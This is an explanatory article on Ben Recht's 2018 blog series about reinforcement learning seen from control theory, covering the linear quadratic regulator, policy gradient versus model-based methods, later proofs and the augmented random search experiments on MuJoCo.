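# Ben Recht's "An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning"

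## What was the series, and why did it begin with linear systems?

"An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning" is a series of fourteen blog posts that Ben Recht, a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, published between January and June 2018. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts on a system, observes the result, receives a number called the reward, and uses this record to choose better actions later. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent the functions the program learns. Recht examined the field from the standpoint of control theory, the older engineering discipline behind autopilots and thermostats, which studies how to steer a system by measuring it and correcting its course.

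Recht researches optimization and machine learning, and the word "outsider" fits his training. In a talk at MIT, *From Learning and Control to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2019) named four graduate courses that had changed his thinking, including statistical learning theory and convex optimization. He said all four are prerequisites for modern reinforcement learning, but he never took a course in reinforcement learning itself.

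Recht gave two aims in the opening post, *Make It Happen*. He wanted to separate what was promising in reinforcement learning from what was probably hype, since claims in press releases had made him suspicious and other researchers had questioned whether the results were reproducible. He also wanted more people to work on it. He reasoned that a program that summarizes a data set can do little harm, while one that acts on the world, such as by driving a car or deciding what people see on Facebook, can bring large returns and catastrophic failures.

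Part 1 appeared on 29 January 2018, and Recht's contents page, *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, followed on 25 June. The first five parts set out the problem and a linear test case, and Parts 6 to 9 cover particular methods. Parts 10 and 11 discuss the simple controllers that industry uses most, and Parts 12 and 13 discuss ways of combining learned models with control theory. Part 14 closes with "actionable intelligence", Recht's proposed name for the common subject of reinforcement learning and control theory. In a bonus post of 26 March, *Benchmarking Machine Learning with Performance Profiles* (2018), Recht reanalysed other researchers' scores on 60 Atari games. He judged DQN, a deep method, practically indistinguishable from a simple method with hand-built features after the same amount of play. However, the DQN scores came from only five runs per game, so the failure to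 find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

The posts grew into a survey, Recht's *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), whose first version has the same date as the contents page. That summer he taught the material at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in a tutorial called *Optimization Perspectives on Learning to Control* (Recht, 2018). He revised the survey in November, and the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems* published it in 2019 (volume 2, pages 253–279).

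People inside the field raised similar doubts. On 14 February 2018, two weeks after Recht's first post, Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google Brain, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a long account of what went wrong in practice. Irpan (2018) wrote that whenever someone asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he said no, and that he thought this was right at least 70% of the time. One of the best methods of the day needed about 18 million frames of Atari play, or about 83 hours, to reach a median score equal to a human's on games that most people pick up in minutes. On a pendulum-balancing task, the simplest of its kind in a standard collection, his own debugged program failed in three of ten runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

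Like Recht, Irpan wanted more research and more researchers. But Irpan was criticizing deep reinforcement learning on large problems, and he was not confident that his criticisms would apply to smaller ones. Recht instead started with the smallest problems that could still show differences between methods.

### Reinforcement learning as control with unknown dynamics

Recht, in *Total Control*, the second post, gave the definition on which the later parts rest. He described a system by its state x, the numbers that suffice to predict its future once outside inputs stop. For a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers, moving straight up and down, the state is its height and velocity, and the action u is the force from the propellers. The dynamics are the rule f that gives the next state:

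x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), e(t))

Here e(t) is a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. At every step the controller receives a reward R(x(t), u(t)), and the aim is to maximize the expected sum of these rewards over the whole run. Because the disturbances make the future uncertain, the solution is a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from the observations so far, rather than a fixed list of actions.

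When the engineer knows f, this is the classical problem of optimal control, and standard optimization software solves it for many systems. Recht frames reinforcement learning as the same problem with f unknown. An engineer may not know how much force a propeller produces at a given voltage, or the heat flows in a data centre may be too complicated to write down. Some famous successes don't fit this description well. In Go, for example, the rules specify f exactly, and the difficulty is the number of possible positions.

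Recht, in *A Game of Chance to You to Him Is One of Real Skill*, described research practice as a game in which the learner tries to get a high reward from few samples. The learner picks a policy and a length L, runs the policy for L steps on the real system or a simulator, gets back the states and rewards, and then picks again. Each run is called a rollout. A total of m rollouts of length L uses mL samples, so 100 rollouts of 1,000 steps count the same as 1,000 rollouts of 100 steps. Recht pointed out that this goal doesn't define the best method, since one method may be the first to reach a modest reward while another reaches a higher reward with a fixed number of samples. Counting samples also ignores computing time. That is reasonable for a physical robot, where every sample takes time and causes wear, but less so for video games, where experience is easy to generate, as Irpan acknowledged.

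Researchers disagree about whether the learner should estimate f. A model-based method first estimates the dynamics from data, then uses that estimate to design a policy. A model-free method skips the estimate and looks directly for a good policy, or for a value function, which gives the total future reward to expect from each state. Defenders of model-free methods argue that finding a policy for one task is often easier than modelling everything the system might do. Recht objected that a purely reactive approach discards what is known about how each moment depends on the last, along with "400 years of enlightenment physics". He added in the survey that "model-free" methods still rely on assumptions, because choosing the form of a value function assumes something about the problem.

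Neural networks don't change this division. They can represent the dynamics, the value function or the policy, and Recht held that deep reinforcement learning adds nothing conceptually different beyond this. If he is right, one can learn a good deal about the methods by first studying them without neural networks.

Control engineers already had a method for learning by repetition, called iterative learning control. A machine repeats a task, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the inputs according to how far the machine strayed from the desired path. Recht wrote that such schemes typically need no more than a few dozen repetitions to exceed human performance, while reinforcement learning needs millions of training examples. These schemes usually start from a reasonable model, whereas reinforcement learning researchers build simulators from known physics and then hide the physics from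 the learner. His figures overstate the gap somewhat, since one repetition contains many samples and following a given path is easier than discovering how to walk. The contrast led Recht to ask whether a coarse model would be enough for real machines to learn quickly.

Recht did not object to model-free control as such. In *The Best Things in Life Are Model Free*, Recht (2018) estimated that around 95% of control systems use PID, a formula with three adjustable numbers that sets the action from the present error, its running sum and its rate of change. In *Catching Signals That Sound in the Dark*, Recht (2018) then used a PID-style correction between repetitions to make a simulated quadrotor follow a hand-drawn path. The results were good after 8 attempts and better after 20, because each correction used the error at every moment of the flight rather than a single total reward.

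### The Linearization Principle

In *The Linearization Principle*, Recht explained why he started with simple models. He proposed that if a learning algorithm does "crazy things" on linear models, which compute weighted sums of their inputs, it will also do crazy things on complicated nonlinear models. He thought a method had to behave well on linear problems to be broadly useful, but that this was not sufficient. He compared this to two kinds of logic puzzle. Fast methods exist for 2SAT, where every condition involves two true-or-false variables, but nobody knows a fast general method for 3SAT, where every condition involves three. Solving 2SAT is little evidence that a method can solve 3SAT, but a 3SAT solver that takes exponential time on 2SAT would be suspect.

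The reasoning holds for a method that its inventors present as general, because such a method should handle linear problems too. It has less force against a method designed for a narrower purpose. Tree search, for example, plays Go by looking ahead through a finite set of moves, and an inability to set a propeller's force to three decimal places would be no reason to doubt it at Go. Similarly, the standard logic-puzzle solvers that chip designers use take exponential time on certain systems of linear equations in zeros and ones, which the elimination method taught in school solves quickly. The solvers are still valuable because the puzzles that arise in chip design seldom look like those systems.

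A harder case for the principle comes from Recht's own post. He and his colleagues had designed linear problems to expose a real weakness in Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks. Adam did no better than random guessing on them, while plain gradient descent generalized perfectly. By the principle, this should have counted heavily against Adam. Yet Adam and its variant AdamW became the usual way to train large language models, and Recht reported in the survey that one reinforcement learning method would not converge for him without Adam and a further adjustment.

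What counts as failure also matters. A method that assumes linearity will naturally beat a general one on linear systems, but the advantage may disappear where the assumption is false. Doing worse than such a method is a milder fault than returning a controller that lets the system become unstable. In the survey's more cautious version of the principle, poor performance on a simple problem "indicates a flaw in the method". Engineers accept flaws when the alternatives are worse, so a linear test works best as a diagnosis. It is most informative when the test problem is ordinary and the cause of the failure would persist in harder settings.

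### The linear quadratic regulator

Recht, in *The Linear Quadratic Regulator*, chose the test problem for control. The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, has linear dynamics,

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + e(t)

where the matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself and B how the actions move it. Control engineers by convention minimize a cost where reinforcement learning researchers maximize a reward. In LQR the cost of each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q sets the price of being away from the target, which sits at zero, and R sets the price of effort.

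For an engineer who knows A and B, the solution works backwards from the end of the run. Suppose the lowest possible cost from tomorrow onwards is a quadratic function of tomorrow's state, xᵀMx. Today's best action minimizes today's cost plus that future cost. Both are quadratic, so the best action is a linear function of today's state, and the resulting total is quadratic again, with a new M. Over a long enough run M settles to a fixed value that satisfies the discrete algebraic Riccati equation:

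M = Q + AᵀMA − AᵀMB (R + BᵀMB)⁻¹ BᵀMA

The best policy is then u = −Kx, with K = (R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA. An engineer can compute K once and use it at every step.

The simplest instance has a single number for its state and A = B = Q = R = 1. Without control, only disturbances change the state. The controller chooses u to minimize x² + u² + M(x + u)², which gives u = −Mx/(1 + M). The Riccati equation reduces to M² = M + 1, whose positive solution is M = 1.618, so K = 1.618/2.618 = 0.618. Each step multiplies the state by 1 − 0.618 = 0.382. Without disturbances, a system that starts at 1 moves to 0.382, then 0.146, then 0.056, at a total cost of 1.618. The total cost would be 2 for a controller that brought the state to zero in one step (K = 1), and about 2.14 for one that made a weaker correction (K = 0.3). The equation M² = M + 1 has a second solution, −0.618, but the engineer discards it because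 its gain would multiply the state by 2.618 at every step.

The backward calculation settles quickly in this example. If M is 1 at the end of the run, the values before it, working backward, are 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615, so the best K hardly changes except in the last few steps. A fixed K is therefore nearly optimal over long runs, though it can be a poor choice over short ones.

Recht openly said that he chose quadratic costs partly for convenience. An engineer usually has to take the dynamics as given but invents the cost function, which Recht called "completely made up". To send a quadrotor to a certain height, one could penalize its distance from that height, penalize the square of the distance, or reward only exact arrival. Since the designer is free to choose, Recht advised starting with costs that make the problem easy to solve. Quadratic costs of this kind are convex, so a search cannot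 get stuck in a false minimum. With these costs, random disturbances that average to zero also raise the total cost by a fixed amount and leave the best K unchanged.

The designer still has to choose Q and R. In the one-number example, raising R from 1 to 10 lowers K to about 0.27, so each step leaves 73% of the error. The controller uses less force but takes longer. Reinforcement learning researchers call such adjustments reward shaping, and Recht regarded them as an integral part of the work, not as cheating.

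Recht defended linear dynamics because many systems are close to linear over the range in which they operate, often because engineers have worked to make them so. LQR puts no limit on force, though real rotors have one, and in this form it assumes that the controller sees the state exactly. Recht has since grown more sceptical of optimal control as a foundation. In *At least it's an ethos?*, written for his graduate seminar, Recht (2026) called most optimal control problems of reasonable complexity intractable and fragile, so that "we're stuck…with LQR". He added that even LQR's robustness to errors in the model disappears once the controller must infer the state from uncertain measurements. These are reasons for caution about LQR as a basis for building machines, but it has an advantage over harder problems as a test of learning methods, because anyone who knows A and B can compute the lowest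 achievable cost and measure exactly how far a learner without that knowledge falls short.

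## Which methods learn to control an unknown linear system with the least data?

LQR becomes a learning problem when the matrices A and B are unknown. In Recht's tests on small problems of this kind, methods that estimated A and B needed far less data than policy gradient or random search, which adjust the controller directly. A large gap remained after a reader helped him correct his first results, and later proofs confirmed the gap for some linear systems.

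### Policy gradient and its variance

Policy gradient requires a policy that chooses its actions at random. Write π(u | τ; θ) for the probability of action u after the history τ, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters. The probability of a whole rollout is then a product over its steps:

p(τ; θ) = ∏ p(x(t+1) | x(t), u(t)) · π(u(t) | τ(t); θ)

The learner wants to raise the expected reward J(θ), which is the integral of R(τ) p(τ; θ) over all possible rollouts. Its gradient is the integral of R(τ) ∇p(τ; θ), which the learner cannot compute without knowing the dynamics. But the chain rule gives ∇p = p ∇log p, so

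∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p(τ; θ) ]

This step, the log-likelihood trick, turns the gradient into an average that the learner can estimate by sampling. The logarithm also turns the product into a sum. The dynamics terms in that sum do not contain θ, so their derivatives are zero:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σ ∇log π(u(t) | τ(t); θ) ]

The learner runs one rollout, multiplies the rollout's total reward by the sum, moves θ a little in the resulting direction and repeats. This algorithm, called REINFORCE, needs no knowledge of the dynamics, and its gradient estimate is correct on average.

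In *The Policy of Truth*, Recht called the method "nothing more than random search dressed up in mathematical symbols and lingo" because the reward enters its formula only as a number. The method differentiates the policy's probabilities but never computes how the reward changes with the action. It has to find that out by trying actions at random, as random search does.

The drawback of this shows up in a one-step problem where the policy chooses a single number, u = θ + sε. Here ε is a standard normal random number and s is the width of the exploration. The gradient estimate is R(u)ε/s. If the reward is a constant c, the true gradient is zero, but the estimate is cε/s, which has mean zero and standard deviation |c|/s.

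Now suppose the reward is 100 + 2u, with θ = 0 and s = 0.1. The true gradient is 2, and the standard deviation of a single estimate is about 1,000. The learner would need about 25 million samples to bring the standard error down to 0.2. Random search in its two-sided form tries a step in both directions and uses the difference:

[R(θ + sε) − R(θ − sε)] ε / 2s

The constant 100 cancels. What remains is 2ε², with mean 2 and standard deviation 2.8, so 200 pairs of trials give the same accuracy.

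The standard remedy in policy gradient is to subtract a baseline b, such as the average of earlier rewards, and use (R(u) − b)ε/s as the estimate. This leaves the mean unchanged, because bε/s averages to zero. With b = 100, the estimate is again 2ε², and it needs one trial instead of the two that random search needs. A baseline also answers Recht's complaint that subtracting a million from every reward would slow the algorithm enormously without changing the ranking of the policies.

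Subtracting the average reward removes only some of the variance in the gradient estimate. In a quadratic example with d numbers to choose, Recht found that the typical size of a single estimate grows as d^1.5 without the subtraction and as d with it. When the system has dynamics, the noise also grows with the length of the rollout, because the total reward reflects the random choices at every step.

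Recht wrote in the blog that a randomized policy is "never better than a deterministic policy", which is true of the problem he had set, where the controller sees the whole state. In the survey he granted that randomized policies can be optimal when the controller sees only part of the state, and in zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock soon loses to an attentive opponent. He also acknowledged that the method is easy to program, and concluded that nobody could tell whether policy gradient or random search was better without looking at specific problems.

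### Estimating a value function or a model

A learner can also use the fact that in LQR the total future cost is a quadratic function of the state. Least-squares temporal differencing estimates the coefficients of that function for a given policy. The total future cost from the present state should equal the cost of this step plus the expected future cost from the next state. Each observed step therefore gives one equation, and least squares finds the coefficients that best fit all of them. Least-squares policy iteration, or LSPI, uses the same method to estimate the total future cost of each action in each state, then switches to the policy that picks the action with the lowest estimate, and repeats.

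Nominal control estimates the dynamics instead. The engineer feeds random inputs into the system, records the states and finds the A and B that minimize the sum of ‖x(t+1) − Ax(t) − Bu(t)‖². They then put these estimates into the Riccati equation as if they were exact. Control engineers call the estimation step system identification and the whole approach certainty equivalence.

The obvious danger is that the estimates are wrong. Recht, in *Coarse-ID Control*, described a remedy that he had developed with Sarah Dean, Horia Mania, Nikolai Matni and Stephen Tu:

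1. Estimate A and B by least squares, as in nominal control.
2. Estimate how far the true matrices may lie from these values, either from a theorem or by the bootstrap, a way of judging an estimate's error by refitting it to many simulated data sets.
3. Solve an optimization problem for a controller that stabilizes every system within that distance and keeps the worst-case cost low.

The third step uses robust control, a branch of control theory about designing a controller for a set of possible systems. Recht's laptop did this computation in well under a second for the small problems in the series.

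Suppose the state has d numbers, the action has p, and the learner has observed T steps. Recht reported that the Coarse-ID controller's cost exceeds the optimum by a fraction of order √((d + p)/T), ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the system. For least-squares temporal differencing, the error in the value function is of order √(d²/T).

The difference comes from how many equations each observed step provides. A step gives d equations about the dynamics, one for each number in the next state, but only one about the value function. With d = 100 and p = 10, A and B contain 11,000 unknown entries, so 110 steps provide enough equations. The value function has only 5,050 unknown coefficients, but it takes 5,050 steps to provide that many equations. The model therefore takes less data to estimate even though it has more unknowns, contrary to the common argument that learning one task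 should be easier than learning a whole model.

Recht warned that comparing worst-case upper bounds is "certainly not valid", since either method may do better than its bound. These two bounds also measure different things: the excess cost of a controller and the error in a value function. He called the comparison suggestive and turned to experiments.

### Two experiments and a correction

*A Model, You Know What I Mean?* (Recht, 2018) used a double integrator, a standard model of an object pushed along a line. At each step, the velocity is added to the position and the force to the velocity. The object starts at rest at position −1 and should reach zero, with a penalty of position² plus force² at each step. Each rollout lasted 10 steps, with random disturbances of standard deviation 0.01, and Recht ran every policy search with 10 random seeds.

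Nominal control needed a single rollout with ten random forces to estimate A and B correctly to three digits and produce a nearly optimal controller. The direct searches took hundreds or thousands of rollouts, even though they had only two numbers to find. The median policy gradient run needed about 4,000 rollouts to match nominal control, and some runs were still unstable after 5,000. Even uniform sampling, which tries random controllers and keeps the best, did better than policy gradient. Recht had already included a baseline in policy gradient, and he suspected a bug in his own code.

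A reader, Pavel Christof, then told Recht by email that policy gradient worked much better with Adam, which adapts the size of each parameter's steps to the gradients seen so far. Recht confirmed this with new results in *Updates on Policy Gradients*. He also fixed an error in his random search program, which had scaled the search direction wrongly. Policy gradient now performed nearly as well as random search, and he no longer had to confine its parameters to a fixed range. It was still worse than uniform sampling and orders of magnitude worse than nominal control. Neither Recht nor Christof could get it to converge with ordinary gradient steps.

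The survey used the corrected method, with Adam and a baseline, and added LSPI. Nominal control and LSPI both found good controllers from ten samples, while policy gradient needed thousands of times as many. The conditions suited identification because the random forces were about a hundred times as large as the disturbances and the true system had exactly the form the learner assumed. But Recht made nominal control estimate all six entries of A and B, although an engineer would normally know all of them except the effect of the force.

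Several people told Recht that plain policy gradient was a strawman and that serious users add better baselines and special solvers. Recht asked why the improved version still lost to random search. He also worried that each added component brings settings that a researcher can tune to one small problem. His second test problem gave that worry some support, because policy gradient did worse when he changed only the random seed, from 1337 to 1336. Still, we can't tell how well a method could do from one person's attempts to tune it.

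The second problem was a rough model of a data centre with three heat sources, each with its own cooler. The state holds the three temperatures, and B is the identity matrix. The matrix A has 1.01 on its diagonal, 0.01 in the entries that link the middle source with the outer two, and zero in the entries that link the outer two with each other.

Each source heats up by itself and passes some heat to its neighbours. Without cooling, the fastest-growing pattern of temperatures doubles about every 29 steps. The objective uses Q = I and R = 1000I, so it penalizes cooling heavily.

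Errors in the model are dangerous when the objective penalizes cooling heavily. For example, the temperature of a single isolated source might grow by a factor of 1.01 per step without cooling. If the engineer estimates the factor as 0.95, the source seems to cool on its own, and the Riccati equation gives a gain K of only 0.009. The temperature then still grows, by a factor of 1.001 per step. An engineer who knew that the estimate could be off by 0.06 would choose a larger gain, such as 0.04, which keeps the temperature stable for every factor in that range.

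Nominal control often failed to stabilize the three-source model in this way. Coarse-ID control did better, and it did only slightly worse with a bootstrap estimate of its model error than with the true error. The model-free methods did far worse, even with ten times as many rollouts. LSPI, which had needed only ten samples on the double integrator, did worse than random search. Recht suggested that this was because LSPI needs a stabilizing controller at every iteration and careful tuning of the discount, the factor by which it shrinks future costs. He considered safety much more important than the amount of data. But he noted that nominal control seems to work well in industry, and he called finding reasonable conditions under which it stabilizes the system a great open problem.

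### What later proofs established

It was unclear whether policy gradient would reach the best controller, because the LQR cost is convex in the sequence of actions but not in the gain matrix K. Two gains can each stabilize a system while the gain halfway between them does not. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2019) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that gradient descent still finds the optimum. The excess cost of any stabilizing K is at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient, so gradient descent cannot stop at a suboptimal controller.

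Fazel and colleagues' result also covers learning from simulated rollouts, where the amount of data needed grows polynomially in the relevant quantities. The search must start from a controller that already stabilizes the system, and the analysis assumes no disturbances after the random starting state. The model-free algorithm in the proof is a form of random search, because it perturbs the entries of the gain matrix K rather than the actions. Fazel and colleagues chose it for technical reasons and thought that REINFORCE might have lower variance.

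Proving that a method converges does not show how much data it needs compared with other methods. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) proves lower bounds for policy gradient, which avoid the weakness Recht had pointed out in comparing upper bounds. It studies stable systems in which control effort adds nothing to the cost and the controller can cancel the predictable part of the next state. It also gives policy gradient two perfect baselines that a real learner would have to estimate: the value function and the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice. The table gives the excess cost after a large number N of rollouts of length L, omitting constants, for a simple family of such systems.

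| Method | Excess cost | Relative size if L = 10, d = 10, p = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal control | at most dp/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, perfect advantage baseline | at least dp²/N | 5 |
| Policy gradient, perfect value baseline | at least Ld²p/N | 100 |
| Policy gradient, effectively no baseline | at least L²d³p/N | 10,000 |

Tu and Recht also proved that no method of this general kind can improve on dp/N by more than a constant factor. The strawman complaint is partly right, because a good baseline removes most of the gap. With a single input (p = 1), the bound for the advantage baseline leaves no such gap. But the results hold only in the limit of many rollouts and for an unusually convenient class of systems.

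*Comparative Study of Q-Learning for State-Feedback LQG Control with an Unknown Model* (Liu, Marelli and colleagues, 2025) showed that system identification followed by ordinary controller design reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, a theoretical limit on the accuracy of estimates, as data accumulate. The paper's version of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, also converged to the optimal controller but took more computation. Policy gradient has improved. *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Li and Xie, 2026) proved that a plain version gets within ε of the optimal cost after a number of interactions of order 1/ε, while keeping the system stable throughout. Nominal control achieves the same dependence on ε, so any remaining advantage for either method must come from the constants and the dependence on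 dimension.

That rate for nominal control comes from Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. If the estimates of A and B are off by ε, the excess cost of the nominal controller is of order ε². The earlier guarantee for Coarse-ID control was of order ε. Since ε shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, the excess cost of nominal control falls as 1/N, while the guarantee for Coarse-ID control falls as 1/√N.

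For example, in the one-number system with A = B = Q = R = 1, an engineer who estimates A as 1.1 gets K = 0.703 instead of 0.618, which raises the cost 1.3% above the optimum. With an estimate of 1.01, the excess is 0.013%. Making the error ten times smaller makes the excess cost a hundred times smaller because the cost curve is flat near its minimum.

This partly answers Recht's open question, but the answer depends on how much data the engineer has. Mania and colleagues stressed that nominal control is guaranteed to stabilize the system only when ε is much smaller than the robust method requires. The robust method's caution is worthwhile when uncertainty is moderate, as in the cooling experiment, but unnecessary when data is plentiful.

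*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) removed a technical condition from the guarantee, which now covers every system that some linear controller can stabilize. The required accuracy depends on the size of M, the solution of the Riccati equation. An engineer with a bound on the estimation error can check whether the controller is safe. However, the paper's bound on the excess cost contains the eighth power of the size of M. Guarantees of this kind are probably too conservative to explain why nominal control works so well in industry.

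Their main subject was a harder problem, in which the learner gets one continuous run and its mistakes count while it learns. Regret is the learner's total cost over T steps minus the best controller's. Recht wrote in the 2018 survey that no known method for this problem was both efficient to compute and optimal. Mania and colleagues then showed that nominal control with small random disturbances added to its actions has regret of order √T, compared with T^(2/3) for an earlier method. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 instead of 10,000. Simchowitz and Foster proved that no algorithm can improve on √T in general, and that the best possible regret is of order √(p²dT), which a simple form of nominal control achieves.

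Regret cannot be much lower because running a good controller doesn't reveal everything the learner needs to know about the system. In the one-number system, a learner who always plays u = −0.618x sees the state shrink by a factor of 0.382. A system with A = 1.309 and B = 1.5 would behave identically under that controller, although its best gain is different. The learner has to depart from the apparently best action to tell the two apart, and each departure adds to regret. However, *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) shows that when some or all control effort is not penalized, regret can grow only as a power of log T, even if the learner never fully identifies the dynamics.

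Model-based methods also have trouble starting safely. According to *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025), existing methods that repeatedly re-estimate the model during a run need either a stabilizing controller to start with or extremely small initial errors. The paper's method avoids both requirements by first adjusting the controller directly, without using an estimated model.

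The case for models is also weaker when the controller cannot observe the whole state or the model has the wrong form. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) gives a lower bound for systems that the controller observes only through noisy measurements, and shows when designs that are fragile in the classical sense also need a lot of data to learn. *Data-Driven Exploration for a Class of Continuous-Time Indefinite Linear–Quadratic Reinforcement Learning Problems* (2025) reports a continuous-time test in which a model-free method converged considerably faster than a model-based one. The model-based method assumed disturbances of constant size and followed a fixed exploration schedule, so the result is evidence against that design more than against models in general.

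The two approaches can also be combined. In *Policy gradient converges to the globally optimal policy for nearly linear-quadratic regulators*, Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024) studied linear systems with a small nonlinear part, where a search from an arbitrary starting point can get stuck. Their learner estimates the dynamics by least squares, designs a controller from the estimate, and then improves that controller by model-free search. They proved that the search reaches the best policy of the form they allow, assuming that the learner knows which nonlinear functions may appear and that no random disturbances act on the system.

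## Did simple random search really match deep reinforcement learning?

In the ninth post, Recht asked whether random search, which had done at least as well as policy gradient on small linear problems, would break down on harder ones. He tested it on the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, then the most popular benchmarks for continuous control. MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and each task rewards a simulated robot for moving forward. The robots range from a swimmer and a one-legged hopper to a humanoid with 22 degrees of freedom.

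His students Horia Mania and Aurelia Guy wrote the program, and the results appeared in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, March 2018). After tuning, random search reached the reward targets on all six tasks with linear policies, usually in fewer rollouts than the published figures for other methods. But some deep methods clearly beat it on two of the tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and many runs failed when the team tried more random seeds.

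### How augmented random search works

The method joined two ideas from 2017. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI kept neural-network policies but trained them by random search. Each processor adds random noise to the network's parameters, runs a rollout and sends out the total reward. The processors can reconstruct each other's noise from shared random seeds, so each sends only one number per rollout, which makes it easy to use many machines. The humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on 18 cores.

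Salimans and colleagues got mixed results when they compared how much data their random search method and TRPO needed. TRPO is a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. To match TRPO's final reward, random search used 7.9 times as many steps on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, but 0.6 times as many on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, instead kept a form of policy gradient and dropped the neural network. They used natural policy gradient, which sizes each update by how much it changes the probabilities of actions. Linear policies trained this way were competitive on most of the six tasks. They also criticized the tasks because every rollout starts from nearly the same position. Their trained walker fell after a small push and could not get up. When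 they varied the starting positions, a linear policy learned to get up, but more flexible policies walked better.

Mania and colleagues trained linear policies by random search. Their policy multiplies the n numbers that describe the state by a matrix M to get the p numbers that describe the action. The basic method starts with M = 0 and repeats three steps:

1. Draw N random matrices δ₁, …, δ_N of the same shape as M.
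2. For each δ_k, run one rollout with M + νδ_k and one with M − νδ_k, where ν is a small number. Record the total rewards r_k⁺ and r_k⁻. This takes 2N rollouts.
3. Replace M with M + (α/N) Σ (r_k⁺ − r_k⁻) δ_k, where α sets the step size.

If adding δ_k gave a higher reward than subtracting it, M moves in the direction of δ_k, and otherwise it moves the opposite way. Augmented random search (ARS) adds as many as three features to this method.

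The first divides each update by the standard deviation of the rewards used to compute it. Once the humanoid walks well, a small change to M can make it fall early, so the rewards vary much more than at the start. Without the division, updates after 300 rounds would be about a thousand times larger than the first ones.

The second feature rescales each state reading by its running mean and standard deviation. Suppose one reading stays between 90 and 100 and another between −1 and 1. Adding 0.01 to the first reading's weight changes the action by nearly 1, while adding 0.01 to the second reading's weight changes the action by at most 0.01. After rescaling, random changes to the two weights have similar effects. Mania and colleagues could not train a linear policy for the humanoid without this feature.

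The third feature ranks the directions by the better of their two rewards and uses only the best b of them. For example, one direction might give rewards of 3,000 and 2,900, and another 900 and 100. The basic update would move M eight times as far along the second direction as along the first, even though both policies in the second direction did poorly. With b = 1, the update ignores the second direction.

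Much of ARS's efficiency came from these features. On Walker2d, ARS with only the first feature needed 392,000 rollouts to reach the target. Adding the second reduced this to 89,600, and adding the third reduced it to 24,000. On Swimmer, however, rescaling the state raised the number of rollouts needed from 100 to 427.

### The results on three seeds and on a hundred

The table shows the average number of rollouts needed to reach a reward target. Mania and colleagues ran ARS on three random seeds and took the other figures from Rajeswaran and colleagues.

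| Task | Reward target | ARS, all three features | Natural gradient, linear policy | TRPO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |

On Humanoid, ARS needed 142,600 rollouts to reach a reward of 6,000, slightly more than the roughly 130,000 that Mania and colleagues estimated for natural gradient. Their best humanoid policy earned about 11,600, more than any other they had found in the literature.

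They also claimed that ARS needed at least 15 times less computation than the method of Salimans and colleagues. A typical humanoid run took 16 processor-hours, compared with 240 for the older method. The ratio depends on the machines and could be anywhere from about 12 to 20. ARS took between 12 and 17 processor-hours on three types of computer, and the older method took 197 on a smaller one.

Some deep methods did better on particular tasks. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns the values of actions from all its past data, scored about 11,500 on HalfCheetah after 10 million steps, while ARS scored 5,024. SAC also scored higher on Ant, with about 2,500 to ARS's 2,072. Two other deep methods, DDPG and soft Q-learning, also beat ARS on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, TRPO reached the target in fewer rollouts than ARS, and its successor PPO earned about 3,500 within a million steps, compared with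 894 for ARS.

Because ARS runs took little compute, Mania and colleagues could repeat the test on 100 new random seeds with the settings they had already chosen. ARS succeeded in about 70% of runs, except on Walker2d, where it succeeded in only 20%. Some of the failed runs were just slow, while others settled on a poor way of moving that small changes could not improve. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

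If 20% of runs succeed on Walker2d, three independent runs will all succeed less than 1% of the time. Yet ARS reached the target on all three original seeds, after an average of 24,000 rollouts. Mania and colleagues had tried many settings on those seeds and reported the ones that reached the target soonest, which probably explains the result.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, had already found that results from a few seeds can be misleading. They ran TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The averages differed enough for a statistical test to indicate that they came from different distributions. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split doesn't show how often five seeds give misleading results. But according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018),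 every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

### Was the comparison fair?

The tuning probably favoured ARS, because Mania and colleagues chose its settings separately for each task. Salimans and colleagues used one set of settings for all the MuJoCo tasks, apart from a single on-off choice, and Rajeswaran and colleagues used the same step size throughout.

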